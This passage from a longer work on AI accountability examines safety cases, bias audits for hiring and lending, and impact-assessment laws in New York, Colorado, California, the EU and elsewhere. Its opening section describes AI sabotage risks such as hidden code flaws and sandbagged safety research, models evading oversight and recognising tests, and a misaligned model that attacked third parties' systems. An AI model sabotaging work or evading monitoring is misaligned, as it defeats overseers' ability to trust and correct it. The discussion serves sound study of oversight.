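Anthropic's safety policy once promised what the company called an affirmative case for sufficiently advanced models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the requirement that the company identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic published a first attempt in October 2025, a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work people gave it. Since revising the policy in February 2026, the company has committed to regular reports on the risks of its models taken together, and some of these reports go to outside reviewers.

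The 2025 report is recognisably a safety case, though it has no diagram. Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe was very low but not zero. It argued that Opus 4 probably had no consistent dangerous goals, that the model would struggle to carry out complicated plans without revealing them, and that people and monitoring software would notice many attempts. The report then examined specific ways sabotage could happen, such as inserting hidden flaws into code or deliberately doing poor safety research.

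Readers can dispute specific steps of an argument like this. The first step relied partly on audits of the model's behaviour. When such audits missed the severity of Mythos 5's misalignment, anyone who had read the earlier report could tell which part of the reasoning to distrust. Anthropic also revised its own estimate of the risk. Developers should revise a safety case this way when new evidence undermines it, but it would have been better to find the problem before the model attacked third parties' systems.

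Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, which are abilities that could cause severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company conducts what it calls a "safety case review" before releasing the model to the public. In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. *All the lab's AI safety plans* notes that company councils approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold, so people inside the company make the judgment, as at OpenAI.

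Google researchers have published one such argument. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues argued that models could not do serious harm by scheming if they were bad at evading oversight and at understanding their own situation. They built 5 tests of the first ability and 11 of the second, and the models of the time performed too poorly to cause concern. The argument was reasonable, but it seems to have held only briefly, judging by how often OpenAI's model Astra recognised tests a year later. Google's later models have probably improved as well.

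### Which arguments outsiders can read

Buhl and colleagues urged governments in 2024 to encourage companies to share their safety cases. Two years later, outsiders can read a lot about how companies write safety cases but few of the finished arguments. Anthropic's reports are the closest to complete published arguments, with some passages removed for security or commercial reasons. Google has published the scheming argument and, alongside new models, shorter accounts of its reviews. OpenAI publishes long system cards and, since September, the rules for its training files, but it appears not to have published a completed file for any particular run. There is also no public dissenting report.

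Some secrecy is justified. A complete account of how OpenAI confines its models would help a thief, and might help a model that had read it during training. Offshore operators don't usually publish their full safety cases either, but the regulator reads them and can reject them. The workers' safety representatives can also get copies, so the people most exposed to the danger can check the argument, an opportunity Hugging Face did not have before July 2026.

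Secrecy also makes a safety case weaker evidence in a dispute. If a company says after an accident that its leaders had reviewed a careful argument, outsiders who can't read it can't tell whether it resembled Anthropic's report or the Nimrod safety case. The dissenting report, its date and the training team's reply would be especially revealing. Keeping these records should help a company show that it took the objections seriously, if it did.

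## Bias tests for hiring, lending and other decisions

A bias audit is a statistical check of whether a system's decisions favour some groups over others. It is the usual way to measure how an AI hiring tool treats applicants. American lawyers made such comparisons long before AI, because a neutral-looking rule can exclude far more of one group than another. They call this disparate impact, and an employer can be liable for it without intending it.

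Taking care is not a complete defence to such a claim, so a bias audit is primarily evidence of how a tool affects applicants, and secondarily of how careful the employer was.

### Rates, ratios and chance

The auditor first chooses which decision to test. Hiring involves several, and an auditor who looks only at which interviewees got jobs will miss a tool that rejected most women before the interviews. The auditor then chooses the groups to compare and the data to use, preferably records of real applicants. Next, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who got through, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.

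If a tool picks 60 of 300 men and 30 of 250 women for interviews, the selection rates are 20 and 12 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.60. Under the four-fifths guideline, federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

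The ratio takes no account of chance, so the auditor also needs a significance test. A common one divides the gap between the two rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Here z is 0.08 ÷ 0.032, or about 2.5. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would appear in only about 1 per cent of samples. American courts have often treated a z-score above about 2 as significant.

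A smaller employer uses the same tool, which picks 6 of 30 men and 3 of 25 women. The ratio is again 0.60, but z is only about 0.8, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 42 per cent of the time. If the tool had picked one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.80.

The first employer needs to find out what caused the disparity. The tool might penalise career breaks, or fewer of the women might hold a licence that the job requires. Only the licence requirement would be easy to defend. The second employer has learned almost nothing, because the true gap could be anywhere from 11 points in the women's favour to 27 points in the men's. That employer should collect more data and shouldn't announce that it found no bias.

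New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) contains both the law and its rules, which include a worked example. The table applies the same significance test to two of the city's comparisons.

| Comparison | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 men, 250 women (invented) | 20%, 12% | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 30 men, 25 women (invented) | 20%, 12% | 0.60 | 0.8 |
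| 797 white and 390 Black applicants (city) | 52%, 44% | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| 412 white men and 17 Native American women (city) | 52%, 41% | 0.79 | 0.9 |

The last row has the only ratio below 0.8 in the city's example, and that result could easily be due to chance. The gap between white and Black applicants passes the four-fifths guideline but is probably real, so an employer that looked only at ratios would worry about the wrong result.

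Significance tests can mislead too. The city's example compares 13 combinations of race and sex with white men. If the tool were even-handed and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 49 per cent chance that at least one looked significant. With a million applicants, even a trivial gap becomes significant. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio and the test, along with the number of comparisons.

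### What the ratio misses

Equal selection rates can hide unequal accuracy. A hiring tool trained on the records of a mostly male workforce might select 20 per cent of applicants of each sex, but choose well among the men and almost at random among the women. The ratio of the two selection rates would be 1.00, yet capable women would lose interviews to less capable women. An auditor has to compare the tool's choices with how people later performed to discover this, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

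Combining groups can also hide a problem. In a second example from the city, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82, which looks acceptable, but the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, because 3 of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men. The law requires auditors to examine such combinations of race and sex, but it doesn't cover disability, pregnancy or age. Age is the basis of *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known current case over a hiring tool.

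For tools that give scores, the city's ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews the top 100, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

Missing information about applicants is probably the most common weakness. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published under the New York law between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 83 per cent of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered the rest. The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* more applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies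 between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

In the example with 250 women, suppose another 100 applicants hadn't stated their sex. With the men's rate held at 20 per cent, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.86. If the employer also disclosed that the tool had selected 16 of those 100, the range would narrow to between 0.45 and 0.86. Using their bounds, Gerchick and colleagues found that in the worst case, where all the unidentified people belong to one group, 70 per cent of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these people resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28 per cent.

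Missing data is an even bigger problem for lenders. American law generally bars them from asking about race when someone applies for a car loan or a credit card, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates make the impact ratio inaccurate.

The data may also come from other employers, because New York lets employers pool their records. This helps small firms but can hide one employer's poor result. For example, ten employers might each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine select 20 per cent of both, and the tenth selects 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. The pooled ratio is 0.95, while the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.50.

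An employer with too few records can use test data instead. About 16 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied used test data, and in some of these the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores do not depend on an applicant's group, so such an audit is bound to look good whether or not the tool is biased.

Finally, the ratio doesn't show whether the employer could have used a fairer method. Suppose the tool in the first example marks people down for career breaks. Without that criterion, it would pick 45 of the 250 women, raising the ratio to 0.90, and the people it chose would do the job just as well as those it picks now. A plaintiff could use that alternative to win a disparate-impact case, but New York doesn't require auditors to look for such alternatives.

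### Why fairness measures conflict

An auditor can't fix all this by adding every measure of fairness, because some are incompatible. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. More people in group A would repay, perhaps because they have higher incomes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and would default | 80 | 50 |
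| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 40% | 10% |

The lender's model is fair by two reasonable standards. In each group, it approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay, and 90 per cent of the people it approves do repay. Yet the impact ratio is 0.63, and an applicant who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. The lender could equalise the approval rates, but only by approving more people in group B who would default or turning away more people in group A who would repay. As long as the repayment rates differ and the model makes mistakes, at least one of these measures must differ between the groups.

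A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier, even after controlling for prior crimes, age and gender (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The software's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both could be right because they used different measures.

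The choice of measure depends on which mistake does more harm. A lender that chooses its measure before seeing the results, and records why, is in a much better position than one that tries five and publishes the most flattering result. It should also question the repayment figures, since past discrimination may have made group B poorer.

### New York's experiment

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must notify candidates who live in the city and explain how to ask for an alternative, though it need not offer one. The penalty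 is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group making up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's numbers. The rules on which data to use mention a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify a statistical test.

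Employers also largely control whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the AI score at 40 per cent and two other criteria at 30 each needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weights the score at 33 per cent and the interview at 34 does not.

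For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. The low numbers don't prove that the others broke the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. The study's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

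Some employers may have kept their audits private. The study puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result could therefore save money by breaking the disclosure law. Employers with good results have less to fear from publishing, so the published audits probably give too favourable a picture of the tools in use.

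In the published audits that the students found, nearly all the ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53 per cent of their 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 4 per cent of ratios are low and an audit has 20 ratios, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

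In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when every group is compared with the most-selected one. The researchers found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Several employers' reports seemed to contain the same results, possibly because the employers had pooled data, so a reader couldn't tell how any one of them used the tool.

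New York's State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline were misrouted. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in a review of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had already published audits, so the review covered the employers making the most visible effort to comply.

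Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. The department refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. This undermines much of the value of the other recommendations, because rejected applicants rarely know whether a tool was used, let alone whether the law covered it.

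Enforcement may become tougher, because the department has more money, more staff, a new research division and, since early 2026, a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, names algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. After more than three years, though, the experiment has produced better evidence about how willing employers are to publish than about whether audits reduce discrimination.

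### The federal retreat

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, has traditionally had three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity. The employer then has to justify the practice as a business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Bias audits mostly supply evidence for the first step.

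The Trump administration has largely abandoned this approach. In April 2025 the president told agencies to give such cases low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they create liability without regard to likely intent and push employers into race-based decisions. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office would limit liability to practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Employers would only have to show that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid purpose, and any alternative a plaintiff proposed would have to work equally well. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To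 Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind judges. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue under it. An employer that stopped testing because of the opinion would be betting that courts will adopt it and that no state will act. For now, though, federal enforcement over an unintended disparity is unlikely.

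Federal law also limits what an employer can do about a bad result. It can't simply set a lower cut-off score for women, because Title VII has banned different cut-offs by race or sex since 1991. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven broke the law when it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did much better, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. An employer faces much less legal risk if it tests a tool before relying on it and changes the criteria for everyone, for example by ignoring career breaks.

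In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that developers who alter a model's outputs because of state discrimination laws might be breaking federal consumer law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) advises developers to be ready to show that any change had a disclosed, legitimate reason. A record of that reason and its disclosure would also help show that they had acted carefully.

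### Testing as evidence in California and other states

In California, Civil Rights Council rules that took effect on 1 October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Under these rules, anti-bias testing, or its absence, is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, the results and the employer's response to them. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, so a plaintiff may be able to repeat the bias calculations.

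Three hypothetical employers used the tool that marked people down for career breaks. The first found the ratio of 0.60 before launch, removed the criterion and tested again, and it can offer all of this in its defence. The second found the same ratio and did nothing, which helps the plaintiff. The third never tested, which the plaintiff can also use against it. Testing doesn't automatically protect any of them, because the rules make it relevant without saying how much it should count.

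Connecticut's 2026 law has a similar provision. According to Arnold & Porter, an employer can't defend itself by saying an automated tool made the decision, but a court may treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor. The word "mitigating" suggests that testing would reduce the consequences of discrimination rather than defeat the claim. In Illinois, amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). State law therefore still gives a national employer reason to test, whatever the federal government does.

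### Whether a passed audit shows care

There is a reasonable case for giving employers credit for bias audits. An audit costs little compared with the harm a faulty tool can do to thousands of applicants, and it can reveal a disparity that no individual applicant could detect. An employer that commissions one every year takes a precaution that many competitors apparently skip. If courts gave audits no weight, employers would have even more reason to avoid learning about their tools, or to hide what they learned.

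However, "passed" has no fixed meaning, because New York sets no threshold and auditors choose their own. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools to have passed even when it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence. An employer can also leave out some periods of historical data if it discloses this. Business groups opposing a California bill on auditing told the legislature that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards, and the New York audits suggest that they were at least partly right.

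An audit should count for more when it uses the employer's own recent applicants, covers the actual cut-off and has few people missing from the data, and for much less when the vendor supplied a pooled report that nobody at the employer examined. The employer's response to the audit matters more than the score. An employer that found a ratio of 0.60 and removed an unnecessary criterion has shown more care than one with perfect ratios from random numbers.

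Even a good audit is evidence only about the kinds of discrimination it measured. Excellent ratios for race and sex don't show whether an employer's hiring process discriminates against a 60-year-old applicant, or one who can't use a timed video interview because of a disability. Both risks are foreseeable, and an employer that tested only what New York requires would have to explain why it didn't test for them.

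## Impact assessments and the laws that reward them

An impact assessment is a written account of an AI system's purpose, the people it affects, the risks to them and what the company has done about those risks. It covers more than a bias audit, which reports a few ratios, but demands less than a safety case, because the company doesn't usually have to argue that the system is safe enough. A company can write one in an afternoon or spend months on it. This variation matters because some legislatures have offered legal protection in return for such assessments, and others have considered it.

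### Colorado's seven items

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) never took effect, but its list of what an impact assessment must contain is a good example. The law would have applied to AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Deployers would have had to assess each system at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification.

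Suppose a letting company with 200 employees uses software that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100, and rejects anyone below 60. The table gives the seven required items with two sets of invented answers.

| Required item | Thin answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, uses, setting and benefits | Helps staff choose reliable tenants | Scores 9,000 applicants a year; staff reject anyone below 60; saves two days per letting |
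| Foreseeable risks of discrimination, and steps against them | The supplier tests for bias | Eviction cases lower the score even if the tenant won, which hurts Black women most; the company now excludes cases that tenants won |
| Inputs and outputs | Applicant data; a score | Income, credit history and court records; a score from 0 to 100 |
| Data used to customise the system | Company data | Three years of the company's own rent records |
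| Measures of performance, and known limitations | Highly accurate | In a trial, 84 per cent of tenants scoring below 60 paid in full, against 92 per cent of the rest; the software sometimes confuses people with common names |
| Openness towards applicants | See our privacy notice | A notice before scoring, and the main reason for any rejection |
| Monitoring and safeguards after launch | Regular reviews | Monthly rejection rates by group; a named manager can suspend the software |

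The performance figures are the most useful entry, because a company that only wrote "highly accurate" would not learn what mistakes its system makes. In the trial, the company let flats to people regardless of their score and found that its usual cut-off would have turned away about five good tenants for every bad one.

It is unclear whether the thin answers would have satisfied the law. Colorado required an analysis of discrimination risks, and a sentence about the supplier is hardly an analysis. But the law required deployers to list only "any metrics" they had used, so a company that measured nothing could apparently leave that item almost blank. The law also limited what deployers had to include to what they reasonably knew or could find out.

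Because much of that information had to come from the developer, Colorado required developers to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, an account of how they had evaluated the system before sale, and instructions for monitoring it. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip its own assessment if, among other conditions, it hadn't trained the system on its own data and it gave consumers any similar assessment the developer had supplied.

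The attorney general could demand to see an assessment, but the state's open-records law didn't apply to it. A rejected applicant would have seen only a notice, the reasons for the decision and a general public statement about how the company managed risks. The assessment concerned only discrimination. The company didn't have to analyse the risk that the software would confuse an applicant with someone who had been evicted, because that mistake could deny the applicant a flat without disfavouring any group. The company also didn't have to consult tenants or conclude that the software was fit to use.

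### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act divides this work between developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. Colorado had no such rule. The rule is valuable because a provider that set its threshold at 95 per cent can't quietly lower it to 90 after seeing the results.

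Some deployers must also write a fundamental-rights impact assessment. It describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people face, who will oversee the system, what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, and how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers don't have to write one, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk.

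California's privacy regulator requires a risk assessment from businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people. The business has to state its purpose in specific terms, explain the system's logic, list the benefits and the harms to privacy, and describe its safeguards. It must also record who contributed to the assessment and who approved it. The declared goal is to stop or restrict the use of personal data when the risks outweigh the benefits, so the assessment has to compare the two. Businesses already using such technology at the start of 2026 have until the end of 2027 to finish their assessments.

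| Document | Who writes it | Harms covered | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's impact assessment (repealed) | Deployer | Unlawful discrimination | Attorney general, on request |
| EU risk-management file | Provider | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Regulators, on request |
| EU fundamental-rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Specific harms to the people affected | Regulator, which the deployer must notify of the results |
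| California's privacy risk assessment | Business using the data | Harms to privacy | State officials, on request; the business also files a summary |

An executive must sign the Californian summary under penalty of perjury. That should discourage outright lies, but a vague assessment can be perfectly truthful.

### Evidence about their quality

Nobody had to write an impact assessment under Colorado's law, so researchers can't study how good those assessments would have been. The EU's duties for high-risk systems haven't begun either. The closest evidence comes from government use of AI and from environmental impact statements, which are an older kind of impact assessment.

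In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on 433 AI systems that the Dutch central government was using or testing. The responsible bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. These bodies knew they might be audited, so private companies that don't expect an audit may well do worse.

In a study published in 1991, the ecologist Ralf Buckley compared the predictions in Australian environmental impact statements with what later happened. The predictions specific enough to test were on average 44 per cent accurate. Where the damage was worse than predicted, accuracy fell to 33 per cent. Physical effects such as water pollution are probably easier to predict than the effects of a new hiring tool. Buckley could check the predictions only because some statements contained numbers. The letting company's informative answers would allow the same kind of check after a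 year, but "regular reviews" is too vague to test.

### How a presumption of reasonable care works

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. If the attorney general sued a company that had complied with the law's specific requirements, including the impact assessment, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care.

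The state would have to prove its case even without the presumption, but the presumption would matter when the evidence was thin. Suppose the letting company proves that it wrote its assessments and sent its notices. The attorney general must then produce evidence that the company was careless anyway, such as an email in which a manager dismissed complaints about mistaken identity. Without such evidence, the company wins. Companies would therefore know in advance which precautions were normally enough, something they can never learn from ordinary negligence law.

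Read literally, the law required a company to prove that it had used reasonable care before a court would presume that it had. This was because the company had to comply with the whole section, which began with the duty of reasonable care. A court would probably have read the condition as referring only to the section's specific requirements.

The law also contained an affirmative defence, which the company had to prove. It protected a company that found and corrected a violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. The company also had to follow a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards agency, together with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The defence was a better incentive than the presumption because a company qualified for it by finding and fixing a problem.

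Deployers had to review every system annually for discrimination, and they had to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. A company that never looked would have nothing to report, but it would lose the presumption because it had skipped the required reviews.

Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. A rejected tenant suing under housing discrimination law would have faced no presumption, and might have been able to use the company's assessment as evidence against it.

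### Why Colorado replaced the law

Levi and Ghaemmaghami report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that critics called the requirements unworkable, bad for innovation and especially burdensome for small companies. The exemption for small deployers partly addressed the last complaint, but it came with several conditions and didn't help small developers. Supporters could reply that a landlord or employer should know most of the seven items before letting software reject people, and that a company that can't say how often its software is wrong has a bigger problem than writing the assessment.

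The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. In April, the AI company xAI sued in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case. Levi and Ghaemmaghami write that federal authorities had never joined a challenge to a state AI law. President Trump had already argued that laws like Colorado's weaken American competitiveness and force developers to take account of race and sex. The law offered some support for the second claim because its definition of discrimination excluded a company's use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

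No court decided whether any of this made the law unconstitutional. The attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, once the attorney general has written the detailed rules.

It drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programme. Deployers must tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision. If the outcome is bad for the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. These rights help an applicant whom the software has confused with someone else more than an impact assessment kept on file would. They help much less against a biased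 cut-off, because an individual can't see a pattern in 9,000 decisions.

Levi and Ghaemmaghami write that the new law avoids mentioning discrimination. Arnold & Porter, however, cites provisions under which existing state discrimination law applies to these systems, developers and deployers share liability according to fault, and a developer isn't liable for discrimination that results from a use it didn't intend. If Arnold & Porter is right, a developer's written description of the intended uses becomes an important defence document.

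The new law can also put a company that tests its software at a disadvantage. A company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, but not if the violation was knowing or repeated. If the letting company tests its software, finds a violation and continues it, it loses the 60 days, whereas a competitor that never tested probably keeps them. The company can avoid this by fixing what it finds, but the law offers no particular reward for testing.

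The Federal Trade Commission objects even to this version. In its July 2026 proposal on altered outputs, as quoted by Arnold & Porter, the agency warned that the new law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one, because its liability rules put pressure on developers to alter outputs, and that federal law might override it. The risk is real if a developer secretly changes accurate results to improve a ratio. But the same objection would apply to any discrimination law, because they all put some pressure on companies to change how they decide, with or without AI. Such changes can also make a score more accurate, as when a landlord stops counting eviction cases that tenants won.

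### California's two attempts

Under California's SB 1047 of 2024, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had a duty to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety, even if no one had been hurt.

The bill let good documents count in a developer's favor without creating a presumption of due care. It gave courts four considerations, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. This is much harder to satisfy with paperwork than Colorado's presumption, because failing to follow an impressive protocol would count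 against the developer. The comparison with competitors has the weakness that Learned Hand identified in the tugboat case, since a whole industry can be careless, but the bill allowed for this by not making the comparison conclusive.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but rejected a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used for critical decisions could be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the bill's threshold, but not of its duty of care, which negligence law already imposes on developers of every size. A year later the state enacted SB 53, which relies on publication and reporting instead.

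An early draft of another Californian bill, SB 813, would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it was sued over an injury involving a model certified by a state-approved private body. Colorado's presumption applied only against the attorney general, but this one would have applied against injured people, who have fewer resources and no power to demand documents before they sue. It would have made sense only if certification was more reliable than a jury's judgment of the same evidence, and nobody had shown that. Legislators removed the presumption before the bill became law.

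### Texas and Utah

Texas still protects companies that find their own violations. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, including use with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can't be held liable if it discovered its own violation through feedback, through testing such as red teaming, or by following state guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised one. Following a framework is not a defence unless the company also found the violation, though summaries of the law often describe it as one.

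The Texan defence is of little use, however. A disparate impact isn't enough to prove intent, so the letting company could ignore an impact ratio of 0.60 without breaking this law. A company that did intend to discriminate would be unlikely to discover its own intent by testing. Texas law also presumes that companies used reasonable care without requiring any documents, so the presumption gives them no reason to test.

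Arnold & Porter notes that Utah added a safe harbour in 2025 for companies that follow recognised compliance frameworks. One of Utah's laws from that year also gives suppliers of mental-health chatbots a defence against certain charges if they filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must provide for tests, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. This requirement ties the policy to users' safety, but the comparison would be very hard to make, because serious harm in therapy is rare and a chatbot's users may be quite different from a therapist's patients.

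### Europe's standards and their new dates

The EU also offers a presumption. If a high-risk system meets harmonised standards, regulators must presume it meets the legal requirements those standards cover. European bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider checks its own compliance and no outside body has to approve the result.

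The value of a presumption based on standards depends on what the standards require. A standard for hiring tools could specify how many applicants a test needs and which groups to compare, or it could require only that the provider have a testing procedure. A committee can agree more easily on the second kind, and the thin answers in the table might satisfy it.

The standards are late, which helped delay the duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028. The Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish.

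Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real". She has a point about the amendments, since postponing a duty doesn't make it lighter. Her claim that the duties are excessive seems weaker. A provider that already tests properly would mostly have to document what it does. One that doesn't would face a large bill, but that is little reason to relax the duties.

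### Liability for defective AI in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Proving the defect and its link to the harm is difficult when the company holds all the evidence, so the directive helps victims in several ways.

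Suppose the X-ray software from the earlier example reaches a European hospital in 2027 and puts a patient with a collapsed lung in the routine queue. The delay injures the patient, and he sues the developer. Once he presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose its relevant test results, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.

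The court also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the patient finds the case too complex to prove even with the documents, he needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, was likely, and the court will presume it. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

Under these rules, good records are valuable mainly because missing records do so much damage to a developer's defence. A developer with a careful test file can hand it over and contest the claim on the facts, but it can't win just by proving that it was diligent. The main exception is a defect that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed, and even that depends on what anyone could have known, not on how hard this developer looked.

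The presumption for broken safety rules would be much stronger if victims could cite the AI Act, but the Act's duties for AI in products don't apply until August 2028. Until then, for about the first 20 months, the patient would need to find a violation of some other safety rule.

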